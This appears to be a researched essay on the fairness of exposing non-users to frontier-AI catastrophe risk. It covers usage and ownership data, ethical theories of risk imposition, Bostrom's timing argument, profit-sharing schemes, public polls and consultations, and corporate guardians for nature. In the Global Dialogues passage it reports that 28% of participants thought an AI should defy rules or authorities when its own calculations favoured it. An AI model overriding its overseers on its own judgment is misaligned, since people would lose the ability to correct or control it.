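Microsoft, which sells AI products, produces its estimates by adjusting its own anonymised usage data. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* notes that the measure omits some newer services, and that Microsoft expects wider coverage to raise China's figure in particular.

Use is also a poor measure of benefit. A student who learns chemistry from a chatbot gains more than someone who asks it to compare toasters, but both count as one user. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports that people in the Global South use AI more for schoolwork and learning skills, while those in the Global North use it more for advice and shopping. Microsoft itself cautions that a high rate of use doesn't show how much a country gains. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* finds that some countries are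 much better than others at using AI to raise output, create jobs or improve public services.

People who never use AI may still gain from it. If AI helps a laboratory develop a cheap malaria vaccine, a farmer who has no phone can still have his children vaccinated. He might also earn more if faster growth in the cities raised the price of his crops. But he could lose income if a chatbot replaced a cousin who sends him money from a call-centre job. Counts of AI users don't measure these effects, so they cannot establish that people offline gain nothing.

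Ownership of AI companies is more concentrated than use of their products. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charitable foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Many people own a little of Microsoft or Alphabet through a pension, but the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, according to the Federal Reserve. Private companies rarely publish full shareholder lists, so it is hard to say how ownership of the leading developers is divided between countries.

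### Adding up gains and losses

This example uses invented figures. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, and will otherwise speed up medical research. The table shows what its release would mean for an investor, a patient with motor neurone disease who would have a one-in-ten chance of a cure and 30 more years of life, and an offline farmer who would get none of the benefits.

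| Person | Years left without the release | Expected loss of life | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 40 | 15 days | $50,000 |
| Patient | 2 | 18 hours | 3 years |
| Farmer | 40 | 15 days | Nothing |

Under expected-benefit reasoning, the release is justified if everyone's gains and losses, weighted by how likely they are, add up to a positive total. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, the expected loss from the risk is 320 million years of life. Ignoring the money, the release would need to help a little over 100 million people as much as it helps this patient to make up for that loss. Far fewer people than that have motor neurone disease, but a model that also sped up research on cancer and heart disease might help enough people.

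The farmer's loss carries weight under this method, because enough losses like his would block the release. The method doesn't take into account that he gets nothing in return. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses expected-benefit reasoning and finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival would accept an even higher risk.

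### Whether the risk works to each person's advantage

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that a benefit to one person does not by itself justify exposing another to danger. He starts from a presumption that nobody may impose risks on others. Strictly enforced, this rule would make ordinary life impossible, since anyone who drives puts pedestrians at risk. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. A pedestrian accepts some danger from other people's cars because she also drives, or because she benefits from the ambulances and delivery vans that use the same roads. In his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

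The patient probably gains from the release if she can afford the drug. The investor also gains if $50,000 is worth 15 days of life to her. The farmer gets none of the benefits and imposes no similar danger on anyone else, so Hansson's principle rules out exposing him, however many patients the model would cure. Phillips's fairness principle would not help him, because he has contributed nothing to the company.

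A company could reply that the relevant system is technological progress as a whole. On this view, the farmer has gained from vaccines and fertiliser, which carried risks for other people, and AI is the next step in that progress. The reply has some force, because no single road or factory benefits everyone it endangers. But if the system is defined broadly enough, past benefits could excuse almost any new danger. Vaccines and fertiliser also didn't threaten to end technological progress itself.

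Hansson's principle suggests a remedy, which is to change the system so that the farmer benefits, perhaps by guaranteeing him cheap medicine or a share of the profits.

### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualists, following the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle that permits an action. They compare individual people's objections without adding them together, so in their view a million mild headaches never outweigh one death.

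In this example, this may favour the patient over the farmer. If the company cancels the release, the patient loses three years of expected life. If it goes ahead, the farmer loses 15 days. Her objection is much stronger than his, even if she is the only patient and eight billion people are in his position. This version of contractualism would therefore allow a release that helped only her, which expected-benefit reasoning would forbid.

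Other contractualists judge objections by what actually happens to people rather than by their prospects beforehand. If the catastrophe occurs, the farmer has the stronger objection, because he loses all 40 years, while the patient would have lost 30 without her cure. But this view makes everyday risks hard to justify. Air travel will eventually kill somebody on the ground, whose objection would be stronger than any passenger's wish for a quick journey. Partly for this reason, the philosopher Johann Frick has defended judging risks by people's prospects.

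Scanlon lets people object to unfairness as well as loss. The farmer could reject a rule that lets others take all the gains from a danger he shares, especially if another rule would serve the patient nearly as well. For example, the company might test the model for six more months, or give medical researchers early access under tight security. His case is weakest if any delay would mean she misses the cure.

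### What delay costs

About 60 million people die every year, mostly from disease. If advanced AI could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in six million deaths that it could have prevented. Those deaths would be as real as deaths from an AI catastrophe, and many of the people who would die are already ill.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the fullest version of this argument. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to those who say superintelligence would kill us all: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in the question.

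Bostrom's simplest model counts years of life. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a young adult, they might live for another 1,400. Launching it would therefore increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

In his fuller models, which allow for progress in safety and for extra years being worth less to someone who already has many, accepting a high risk is still often the best choice. Giving more weight to the worst off shortens the wait further, because people who are already dying have little time to wait. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

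A rough calculation shows that a pause can be worthwhile even on these terms. Around 0.8% of people die each year, so if a launch would end ageing, about 0.8% of the possible beneficiaries would die during a year's delay. More people would still live to benefit if the year's safety work cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but fewer would if it cut the chance only to 9.5%.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. By the same arithmetic, someone with only a 1% chance of getting the treatment would still gain from a launch that carried a 25% risk of killing her. Many people would refuse that gamble, and it is not obvious that they would be wrong. If the farmer had no chance of treatment, he should accept no risk at all. Bostrom also grants that waiting becomes considerably more attractive if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence.

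Bostrom notes that the model's probability can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would think the first launch monstrous, and a method that only adds up years of life cannot explain why.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Someone his age should gain more than a child from a rapid cure for ageing, so his objection isn't selfish. A reply in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that parents' wish for their children to live happily favours a longer wait, though people's hopes for their own parents favour a shorter one.

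The analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the goal of minimising existential risk for its own sake, according to its introductory note. Future people might gain most from success, since they could inherit an enormously richer and healthier world for thousands of years. But, as in Jones's model, they would lose very little from a short delay. In a 2003 article, Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The case for hurrying therefore rests mainly on the interests of people alive now who cannot wait, like the patient.

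### Sharing the profits

If AI companies are going to take the risk anyway, they could at least share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that these companies sign a binding promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits. The clause would apply only to profits far larger than any company has earned, such as 1% of the world's output. A company that signed early would probably never owe anything, and it might win goodwill from staff and governments. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American corporate law would allow directors to agree to the clause.

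The high threshold makes the clause easy to sign but limits what it can do. A company with $500 billion in annual profits would owe nothing. A company could also keep its profits below the threshold by spending more on data centres. And a company rich enough to owe money under the clause might be powerful enough to ignore it.

None of the leading developers appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, before the clause was proposed, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and promised anything beyond the caps to its non-profit parent. The 2025 reorganisation replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a stake that has value long before profits reach a windfall, which is an improvement, but it no longer receives everything above a limit. It said it would first commit $25 billion to curing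 diseases and protecting society against AI's dangers. That could help patients and perhaps farmers, but neither group has any right to the money.

Governments could tax AI companies' profits, which doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill. But the United States would collect much of the money from American companies and would have no obligation to spend it on farmers in other countries. Paying for internet connections in poor countries would reach those farmers more directly, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from AI.

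Suppose a company made $2 trillion in a year when world output was $110 trillion, and gave away half of what it made above 1% of that output. Divided equally among everyone in the world, the payment would be about $56 per person. If a life is valued at a tenth of the American value of a statistical life, a one-in-a-thousand risk of death comes to $1,420, which would take about 25 years of such payments to match. Still, $56 a year is worth having for a very poor family, and secure payments could help satisfy Hansson's requirement that the system work to the farmer's advantage.

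But the money would arrive only if the company succeeded and the catastrophe didn't happen. It would pay survivors for a danger that had passed, and people who were never born because of a catastrophe would receive nothing. It also wouldn't give their interests much weight when the company decided whether to release the model, because the payment would be the same whether the risk had been one in a million or one in ten. A charge for expected deaths, paid to the people at risk before the release, would rise with the danger and reach the farmer regardless of the company's profits. He still wouldn't have agreed to the risk, and a low price might reflect only how badly he needed the money.

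## Polls and consultations of the global public on AI risk

People who have never agreed to the risk of an AI catastrophe can still be asked about it. Pollsters put short questions to a large sample and record people's first answers. Organisers of structured deliberations give a smaller group evidence and time to argue before asking for their views. Some AI companies also collect public input for their own use, usually to help them write the rules their models follow.

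### Polls on the pace of AI

For *Concern and excitement about AI*, Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in 2025. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that half of Americans were more concerned, a share matched only in Italy, compared with 16% of South Koreans. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, so respondents who said they were concerned may not have been thinking about extinction.

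American pollsters have asked more directly about slowing AI development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* both date from 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it has an interest in the result. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a September 2026 survey by the research firm Public First for Politico. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the newest poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

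| Poll of American adults | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 (1,509 people) | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 (2,000 people) | When superhuman AI should be developed, if ever | 64% not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
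| Politico, September 2026 (2,064 people) | Whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| AP-NORC, autumn 2026 | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In each poll, people who wanted more caution clearly outnumbered those who wanted to press on. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

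Politico also asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze, 17% of people thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% of the sample saw a moderate or greater risk and still didn't support a pause. They may have thought a pause wouldn't work, or that the benefits were worth the risk. Some may have answered quickly.

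A manager deciding on a release would need to know how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept, and in return for what. Questions about pausing don't measure this, because someone who wants a pause might accept a one-in-a-million risk but not a one-in-a-hundred risk. Asking for numbers is difficult too. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people gave the likelihood of extinction on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%, so anyone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to answer either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

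These polls on pausing and slowing down also covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the people at risk.

### How wording changes the answer

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports the results of two versions of a question that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an American group, asked in 2023 about whether AI development should slow down or speed up. In one version, 72% preferred slowing down and 8% speeding up. In the more detailed version, 72% still preferred slowing down, but support for speeding up rose to 15%. The share who chose neither fell from 20% to 13%, so the extra detail seems mainly to have moved people who had no firm view.

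Wording may also explain part of the gap between Verasight's 67% support for a pause and Politico's 48%. Verasight described the pause as temporary, proposed by "some experts", and limited to very capable systems. Politico's poll began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, which might have been expected to raise its figure. The two polls also used different samples and were conducted a year apart, so wording is unlikely to be the only cause.

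In a Gallup poll, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if that meant fewer rules. Because the question stated a drawback of caution, it provides better evidence than a question that mentions none. But "more slowly" is vague, and people might answer differently if they knew that a delay would hold back a treatment they needed.

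Campaigners can also change a result when they retell it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5% who supported fast, unregulated development from 100%. His description fits the 64% who wanted developers to wait or never build superintelligence, but the other 31% had expressed neither view.

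### What AI companies asked the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them online. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the resulting constitution. This model showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Anthropic later chose a principle about disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.

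*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but points out that it works by a kind of majority rule. The winning principles govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manners can use another one, but nobody could opt out of a majority's decision to accept a risk of extinction.

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering ten grants of $100,000 for outside experiments on how the public could help decide the rules for AI systems. It said from the start that the results would not bind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that the experiments ran into frequent shifts in opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising subjects.

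Two years later, OpenAI ran its own study, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, were given prompts with no obviously right response. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, although OpenAI admits that another model might interpret the Spec differently.

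Researchers, and in some cases an AI model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by an AI consultancy, reports that OpenAI reworded a rule on political content to make clear that models may write for a broad audience about any politician or party. Many participants also wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

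OpenAI doesn't seem to have given anything up by rewording the rule. It also says public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. The limits on helping people make weapons are near the top, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

Meta has held what it calls community forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a 2023 forum, about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should give advice and how humanlike they should be. Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after they read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. The results should therefore reflect more thought than a poll's, but they were only advice to Meta.

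The Collective Intelligence Project also runs a series called Global Dialogues. *Democracy and AI*, the organization's review of 2025, counts six rounds with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Some questions came close to the subject of human control, and 28% of participants thought an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities when its own calculations pointed to a better result. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. The questions and samples are too different to show that one group is more cautious, but a company could find support in these results either for keeping AI under human control or for letting it go against the rules.

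The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI developer Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It doesn't name any release that a company delayed or cancelled because of the results. The project also depends on cooperation with the industry, and its partners include Anthropic and OpenAI.

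All these company exercises concerned how a model should behave, or how the public might help decide that. No company used them to ask whether it should build a more powerful model, or how soon. A participant could approve of every answer a model gives and still wish the company had waited two years to build it. The companies also kept the final decision in every case.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly that a company doesn't run can ask about the pace of AI development. Organisers choose its members from the public by lottery, so that the group roughly resembles the whole population, then give them time to study a subject and make recommendations. In 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss university, held one for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, the 40 members made 20 proposals for governing AI, centred on privacy, transparency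 and meaningful human control. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that urges the British government to set up a permanent assembly on AI.

A worldwide assembly is harder to organise but seems feasible. *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes one on food and climate, whose 105 members met online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies set out options for doing something similar for AI, after interviews and workshops in 2024. The campaign group Citizens' Track on AI wants such deliberation to become a regular part of international talks.

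In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang, propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI. They argue that AI companies and the American and Chinese governments would all do better if everyone slowed down, but that each races because it doesn't trust the others to hold back. Each needs assurance that the others will slow down too, which requires some way of checking what rivals are doing and a witness that all sides find credible. Evaluators hired by the companies cannot be that witness, since a rival government has no reason to believe them.

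The argument depends on the rivals preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A rival that would rather win will keep racing even if it trusts the others. President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. He could hold that position because he wants to win, or because he would prefer a shared slowdown but doesn't trust China to take part. An assembly might also struggle to persuade a government that ignores its own voters, and 67% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

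In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. They would study AI for three months, then select three model constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public. Companies could choose whether to adopt one, but the federal government would buy AI only from those that did.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

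Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, had seen officials hold public meetings and then do what they had already planned. In 1969 she described eight degrees of participation as the rungs of a ladder. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can learn, speak and even give formal advice, but officials are free to ignore them. Arnstein called this tokenism, and it closely matches token weight. Citizens share or hold the power to decide only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

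| Exercise | What participants decided | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Nothing | Consultation |
| Anthropic's public constitution | The principles for an experimental model, but not for a product | Consultation |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | Nothing, though OpenAI drew on their rankings | Consultation |
| Meta's community forum | Nothing, though Meta received their views | Consultation |
| Global Dialogues | Nothing, though companies and governments could use the data | Consultation |
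| Swiss citizens' assembly | What to recommend | Placation |
| Frazier's proposed council | Which constitutions qualify a company for federal contracts | Delegated power |

OpenAI's grants are hard to rank because they funded research into participation, not a consultation on a particular decision. The public constitution could rank higher if judged only by the experimental model, which Anthropic trained on principles the public had chosen. Frazier's council would have real power over how models behave, but not over when companies release them.

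Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* quotes a 2025 statement whose signatories demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". If a government enforced the ban, the public would have something close to a veto over the companies' plans. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as buy-in, and the difference between 48% and 67% support for a pause suggests that the result could depend a lot on who writes the question.

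The ladder can mislead when the participants are only a small part of the people affected. Participants in OpenAI's study wanted more tailored political content, and would have got it if the study had been binding. But they judged answers one at a time, and were not asked to consider what would happen if campaigns used the tool on millions of voters. By refusing, OpenAI gave its participants less power but may have protected many other people. About 1,000 volunteers have no more right than a company to accept a danger on behalf of eight billion people.

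### Whether to ask the public at all

The usual argument for consulting the public is that people should have a say in what endangers them. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) adds the practical argument that public involvement could ease anxiety and increase the adoption of AI. That might persuade a company to consult the public, but it is also a reason to be suspicious of the company's motives. A company that mainly wants to calm its customers can do so by making them feel heard, even if it ignores what they say, which would put the exercise near the bottom of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation.

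Sceptics reply that most people know too little about AI to judge its dangers, which is a serious objection to using a poll to estimate the risk. The 17% of Americans who think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity are unlikely to have studied the evidence. But specialists disagree too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given very high figures. Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 15.6% thought much faster progress over five years would be best for humanity, and 4.8% thought much slower progress would be.

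Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least worried. Learning about AI safety may have made the other experts more worried, or experts who were already worried may have read more about it.

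The objection is weaker when the question is what risk to accept. An engineer may know better than the farmer whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but she has no special knowledge of how much danger he should bear for other people's medicine. It would be sensible for specialists to estimate the risk and for the public to say how much it would tolerate. Deliberation suits this better than polling, because participants can learn what the specialists disagree about before they answer.

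A fair sample is also hard to reach. OpenAI's study excluded people who cannot read English, and internet panels exclude the two billion people who are not online. Pew Research Center found that people who use the internet less often are particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, so online samples may understate concern. The organisers of the global assembly on food and climate used local partners to find members and help them take part, which is a way to include people whom online surveys miss. But with 105 members, each represents about 76 million people.

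Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50%, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and to differences in the questions and dates. Selecting people by lottery reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can decline. EPFL's organisers started from 7,000 random addresses to find their 40 members.

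Whoever pays for a consultation can keep awkward questions out of it. OpenAI chose the prompts for its own study, and the Collective Intelligence Project invites AI companies, among other organisations, to submit questions to its *Global Dialogues*. An independent organiser could ask about the pace of AI development, as pollsters already do, but that would give companies no reason to act on the answers.

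Even a poll with a perfectly representative sample would not amount to consent. If 90% of humanity approved of releasing an AI system, the other 10% would face the same danger as those who had agreed to it. Democracies often overrule minorities too, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision later, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Pollsters cannot ask people who will be born in 2080, so living people would have to speak for them. Today's children are the most similar group pollsters could reach, but polls of adults exclude them. Views on AI do seem to vary with age. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more worried about AI than those aged 60 or over. The Swiss organisers went a little further than most pollsters by inviting people aged 16 and over.

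## Cases of companies that gave absent parties a representative

Courts have long appointed guardians for infants and other people who cannot speak for themselves. Since 2022 a few companies have copied the idea by giving nature or future generations a representative at the top of the firm. These representatives are proxies, meaning people or bodies that speak or decide for a party that cannot.

### The guardian model

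The American legal scholar Christopher Stone proposed in the early 1970s that natural objects should have guardians too. In *Should Trees Have Standing?*, Stone (2010) explains what this would change. Suppose a factory pollutes a river that runs past Jones's land. Jones can sue for his own loss and keep the damages, or accept a payment to let the factory continue, regardless of the harm to the fish. Under Stone's proposal, a guardian would sue in the river's name, the court would measure the harm to the river itself, and the damages would go towards restoring it.

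Under Stone's proposal, an environmental group could apply to a court to become a river's guardian. It might then inspect the site, monitor pollution and speak for the river at official hearings, and the court could replace it if it had a conflict of interest. Stone wanted a guardian outside the government because the Department of the Interior, which already looked after federal land, had several goals and many interest groups to satisfy.

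Stone rejected the objection that a guardian cannot know what a river needs. He said he could tell when his lawn needed water more reliably than the Attorney General could tell when "the United States" wanted to appeal a judgment.

Future people are harder to represent than a lawn. In 1992 Malta proposed an official guardian for them, who could argue their case at the United Nations but would have no power to make decisions. Stone supported the idea but saw problems. A policy might benefit the next few generations and harm people living 200 years from now, and the guardian would have to choose between them. Future people's tastes will also depend on what we leave them. If all songbirds died out, people who had never heard one might be content with electronic sounds.

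His discussion suggests five things that a proxy needs:

- a mandate that sets out whose interests it represents and what it should try to achieve
- information, including facts that managers would rather not volunteer
- independence from the people who profit from the decision
- a power to decide or block
- someone to answer to, who can replace it if it does the job badly

Independence matters because a proxy who shares in the profits can change sides, as some spokespeople in the Japanese experiment did. A proxy without the power to decide or block has to rely on persuasion, and managers can hear the proxy out and then carry on as before.

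### A soap company's seat for nature

In September 2022 Faith In Nature, a soap and haircare company in Manchester with about 100 staff, gave nature a seat on its board. According to Boodle Hatfield's *Nature takes a seat in the boardroom* (2022), the company's articles, its basic legal rules, now require "at least one Nature Guardian who acts on behalf of Nature". The articles define nature as the natural world and all non-human species, so the guardian has no mandate to speak for future people.

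The first guardian was Brontie Ansell, a law academic who had helped design the scheme. The University of Essex's *Essex academic helps first company to appoint Nature to management board* (2022) compares her role to that of a child's guardian. Juliet Rose, a plant scientist at the environmental charity Eden Project, succeeded her in 2024.

The guardian has good access to information. Faith In Nature's *Nature on the Board Year 2 Report* explains that she decides which matters concern nature and can consult any expert she needs. She meets managers every fortnight between quarterly board meetings. Her power is more limited because she has only one vote. The board cannot hold a valid meeting without her, so in theory she could stall a decision by staying away, but doing so might breach her duties as a director.

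She most clearly influenced a decision about palm oil. The company had backed early research by the Sumatran Orangutan Society into a less harmful source of the oil. In 2024 the charity proposed a larger and much more expensive second phase, and the directors worried that the oil would cost too much to use in their products. The guardian agreed to drop the project on condition that the company set aside the money it would have invested and spend it on research into alternative oils. The board accepted unanimously.

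The guardian's condition committed the company to spending money it could have kept. But she didn't reverse the commercial decision to abandon the project, and since nobody voted against her condition, we can't know whether she could have won a dispute.

Faith In Nature's board rarely votes. Only two decisions went to a vote in the first year, both unanimous, and the company's *Nature on the Board Year 3 Report* records none in the third. The company takes this as a good sign, because staff now ask "What would Nature say?" before a proposal reaches the board. Without being asked by the guardian, its buyers chose tea tree oil from farmers who were restoring koala habitats. The lack of opposing votes could mean that the guardian shapes plans early enough not to need to oppose them, or that the guardian seldom objects to anything.

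An outside study could help to tell the two apart. Faith In Nature's *Studying the effects of Nature on the Board* (2023) announced a two-year study by the University of Sydney, but the results were still unpublished when the company issued its third report. In that report, Faith In Nature says it would "absolutely not" have done as much without the seat. But the company had been selling natural products for nearly 50 years before it created the seat, so its guardian and its marketing department probably want many of the same things. A guardian at a frontier AI company, by contrast, might have to ask the company to give up billions of dollars.

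### One seat for nature and the unborn

House of Hackney, a London company that sells wallpaper and fabrics, went further in October 2023 and created a single directorship for "Mother Nature and Future Generations". Ansell held this seat for the first year too. In its report for January 2023 to March 2024, the company said she had a budget, access to all the information she needed and time to research an issue before giving a view. The leadership said it would consider giving her a veto in future.

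House of Hackney credits her with helping to create a structure to protect its mission, three strategic priorities and guidelines for each department. Her discussions with the company also led to a campaign to make dictionaries include humans in their definition of "nature", and two Oxford dictionaries amended their entries. The company says that considering nature and future generations means saying "no more" to certain revenue streams. Its account of the directorship doesn't name those revenue streams, so it is hard to tell whether considering future generations has cost the company any money.

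The two clients this seat represents can also disagree. Stone imagined a large project that would probably benefit future people but endanger whales. A guardian for future generations might accept it, while a guardian for whales would oppose it. If one person represents both, she has to settle the conflict privately before she speaks, and the other directors may never hear the arguments for the losing side.

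About 25 other organisations, including river trusts, public bodies and arts organisations, had adopted Faith In Nature's model by February 2026, according to the company's *Nature needs better ideas. Here's one of them. Nature's Boardroom, out now* (2026).

### Patagonia's trust

A proxy that owns the voting shares has far more power than one with a single board seat. *Onboarding Nature* (2024), a toolkit for businesses, calls this arrangement "Nature as Shareholder" and gives the outdoor clothing company Patagonia as an example. In 2022 the founder's family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, all non-voting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that spends its dividends on protecting the environment. Patagonia expected to pay the collective about $100 million a year.

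The trust can choose Patagonia's directors and refuse to sell the company, so no outside buyer can force Patagonia to drop its environmental aims. *Navigation Guide*, an online handbook on representing nature, says the transfer locked in those aims permanently. But people must still interpret them, and the family and its advisers oversee the trust, which makes it less independent than a guardian from outside the company. The family had already made the largest sacrifice when it gave away the shares, so a better test of the trust as a proxy would be whether it refused something profitable that Patagonia's managers wanted.

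### What company law adds

A director who represents nature has the same legal duties as the other directors. In Steptoe's *The Guardian Quotes Simon Tilling on Company's Decision to Appoint Director*, the lawyer Simon Tilling points out that these include a duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are its shareholders. The director therefore may not simply put nature first, as a guardian must put a child first, unless the company has adopted wider purposes in its articles.

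Section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires all company directors to have regard to the long-term consequences of their decisions and to the effects on employees, the community and the environment. But directors owe this duty to the company, so a farmer who never uses AI could not sue them for ignoring him. A shareholder can ask a court for permission to sue on the company's behalf. ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, tried this in 2023 over the directors' climate strategy, and the High Court refused permission.

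Shareholders can usually get rid of the proxy as well. A simple majority can remove a director, and three-quarters of the votes are normally enough to change a company's articles.

American benefit corporations go a step further. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are both benefit corporations registered in Delaware, where directors of such companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people "materially affected" by the company's conduct. That wording is close to Freeman's broad definition of a stakeholder and seems to cover the farmer. But under the same law, directors owe him no duty because of that interest. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and in an unlisted company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be a $20 billion stake in a company worth $1 trillion.

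### Public commissioners with longer records

Governments have also tried appointing representatives for future generations. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. Welsh ministers appoint the commissioner, who can review a public body's decisions and make recommendations. The commissioner has no veto, but the body must follow the recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing.

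The best-known case is a motorway that the Welsh government planned to build around Newport for well over £1 billion. The commissioner opposed it, but a planning inspector recommended it after a long public inquiry. The first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited the cost and said he would have refused the road anyway because he gave more weight to environmental harm than the inspector had. The commissioner may have influenced that judgement, but the cost alone would have stopped the road.

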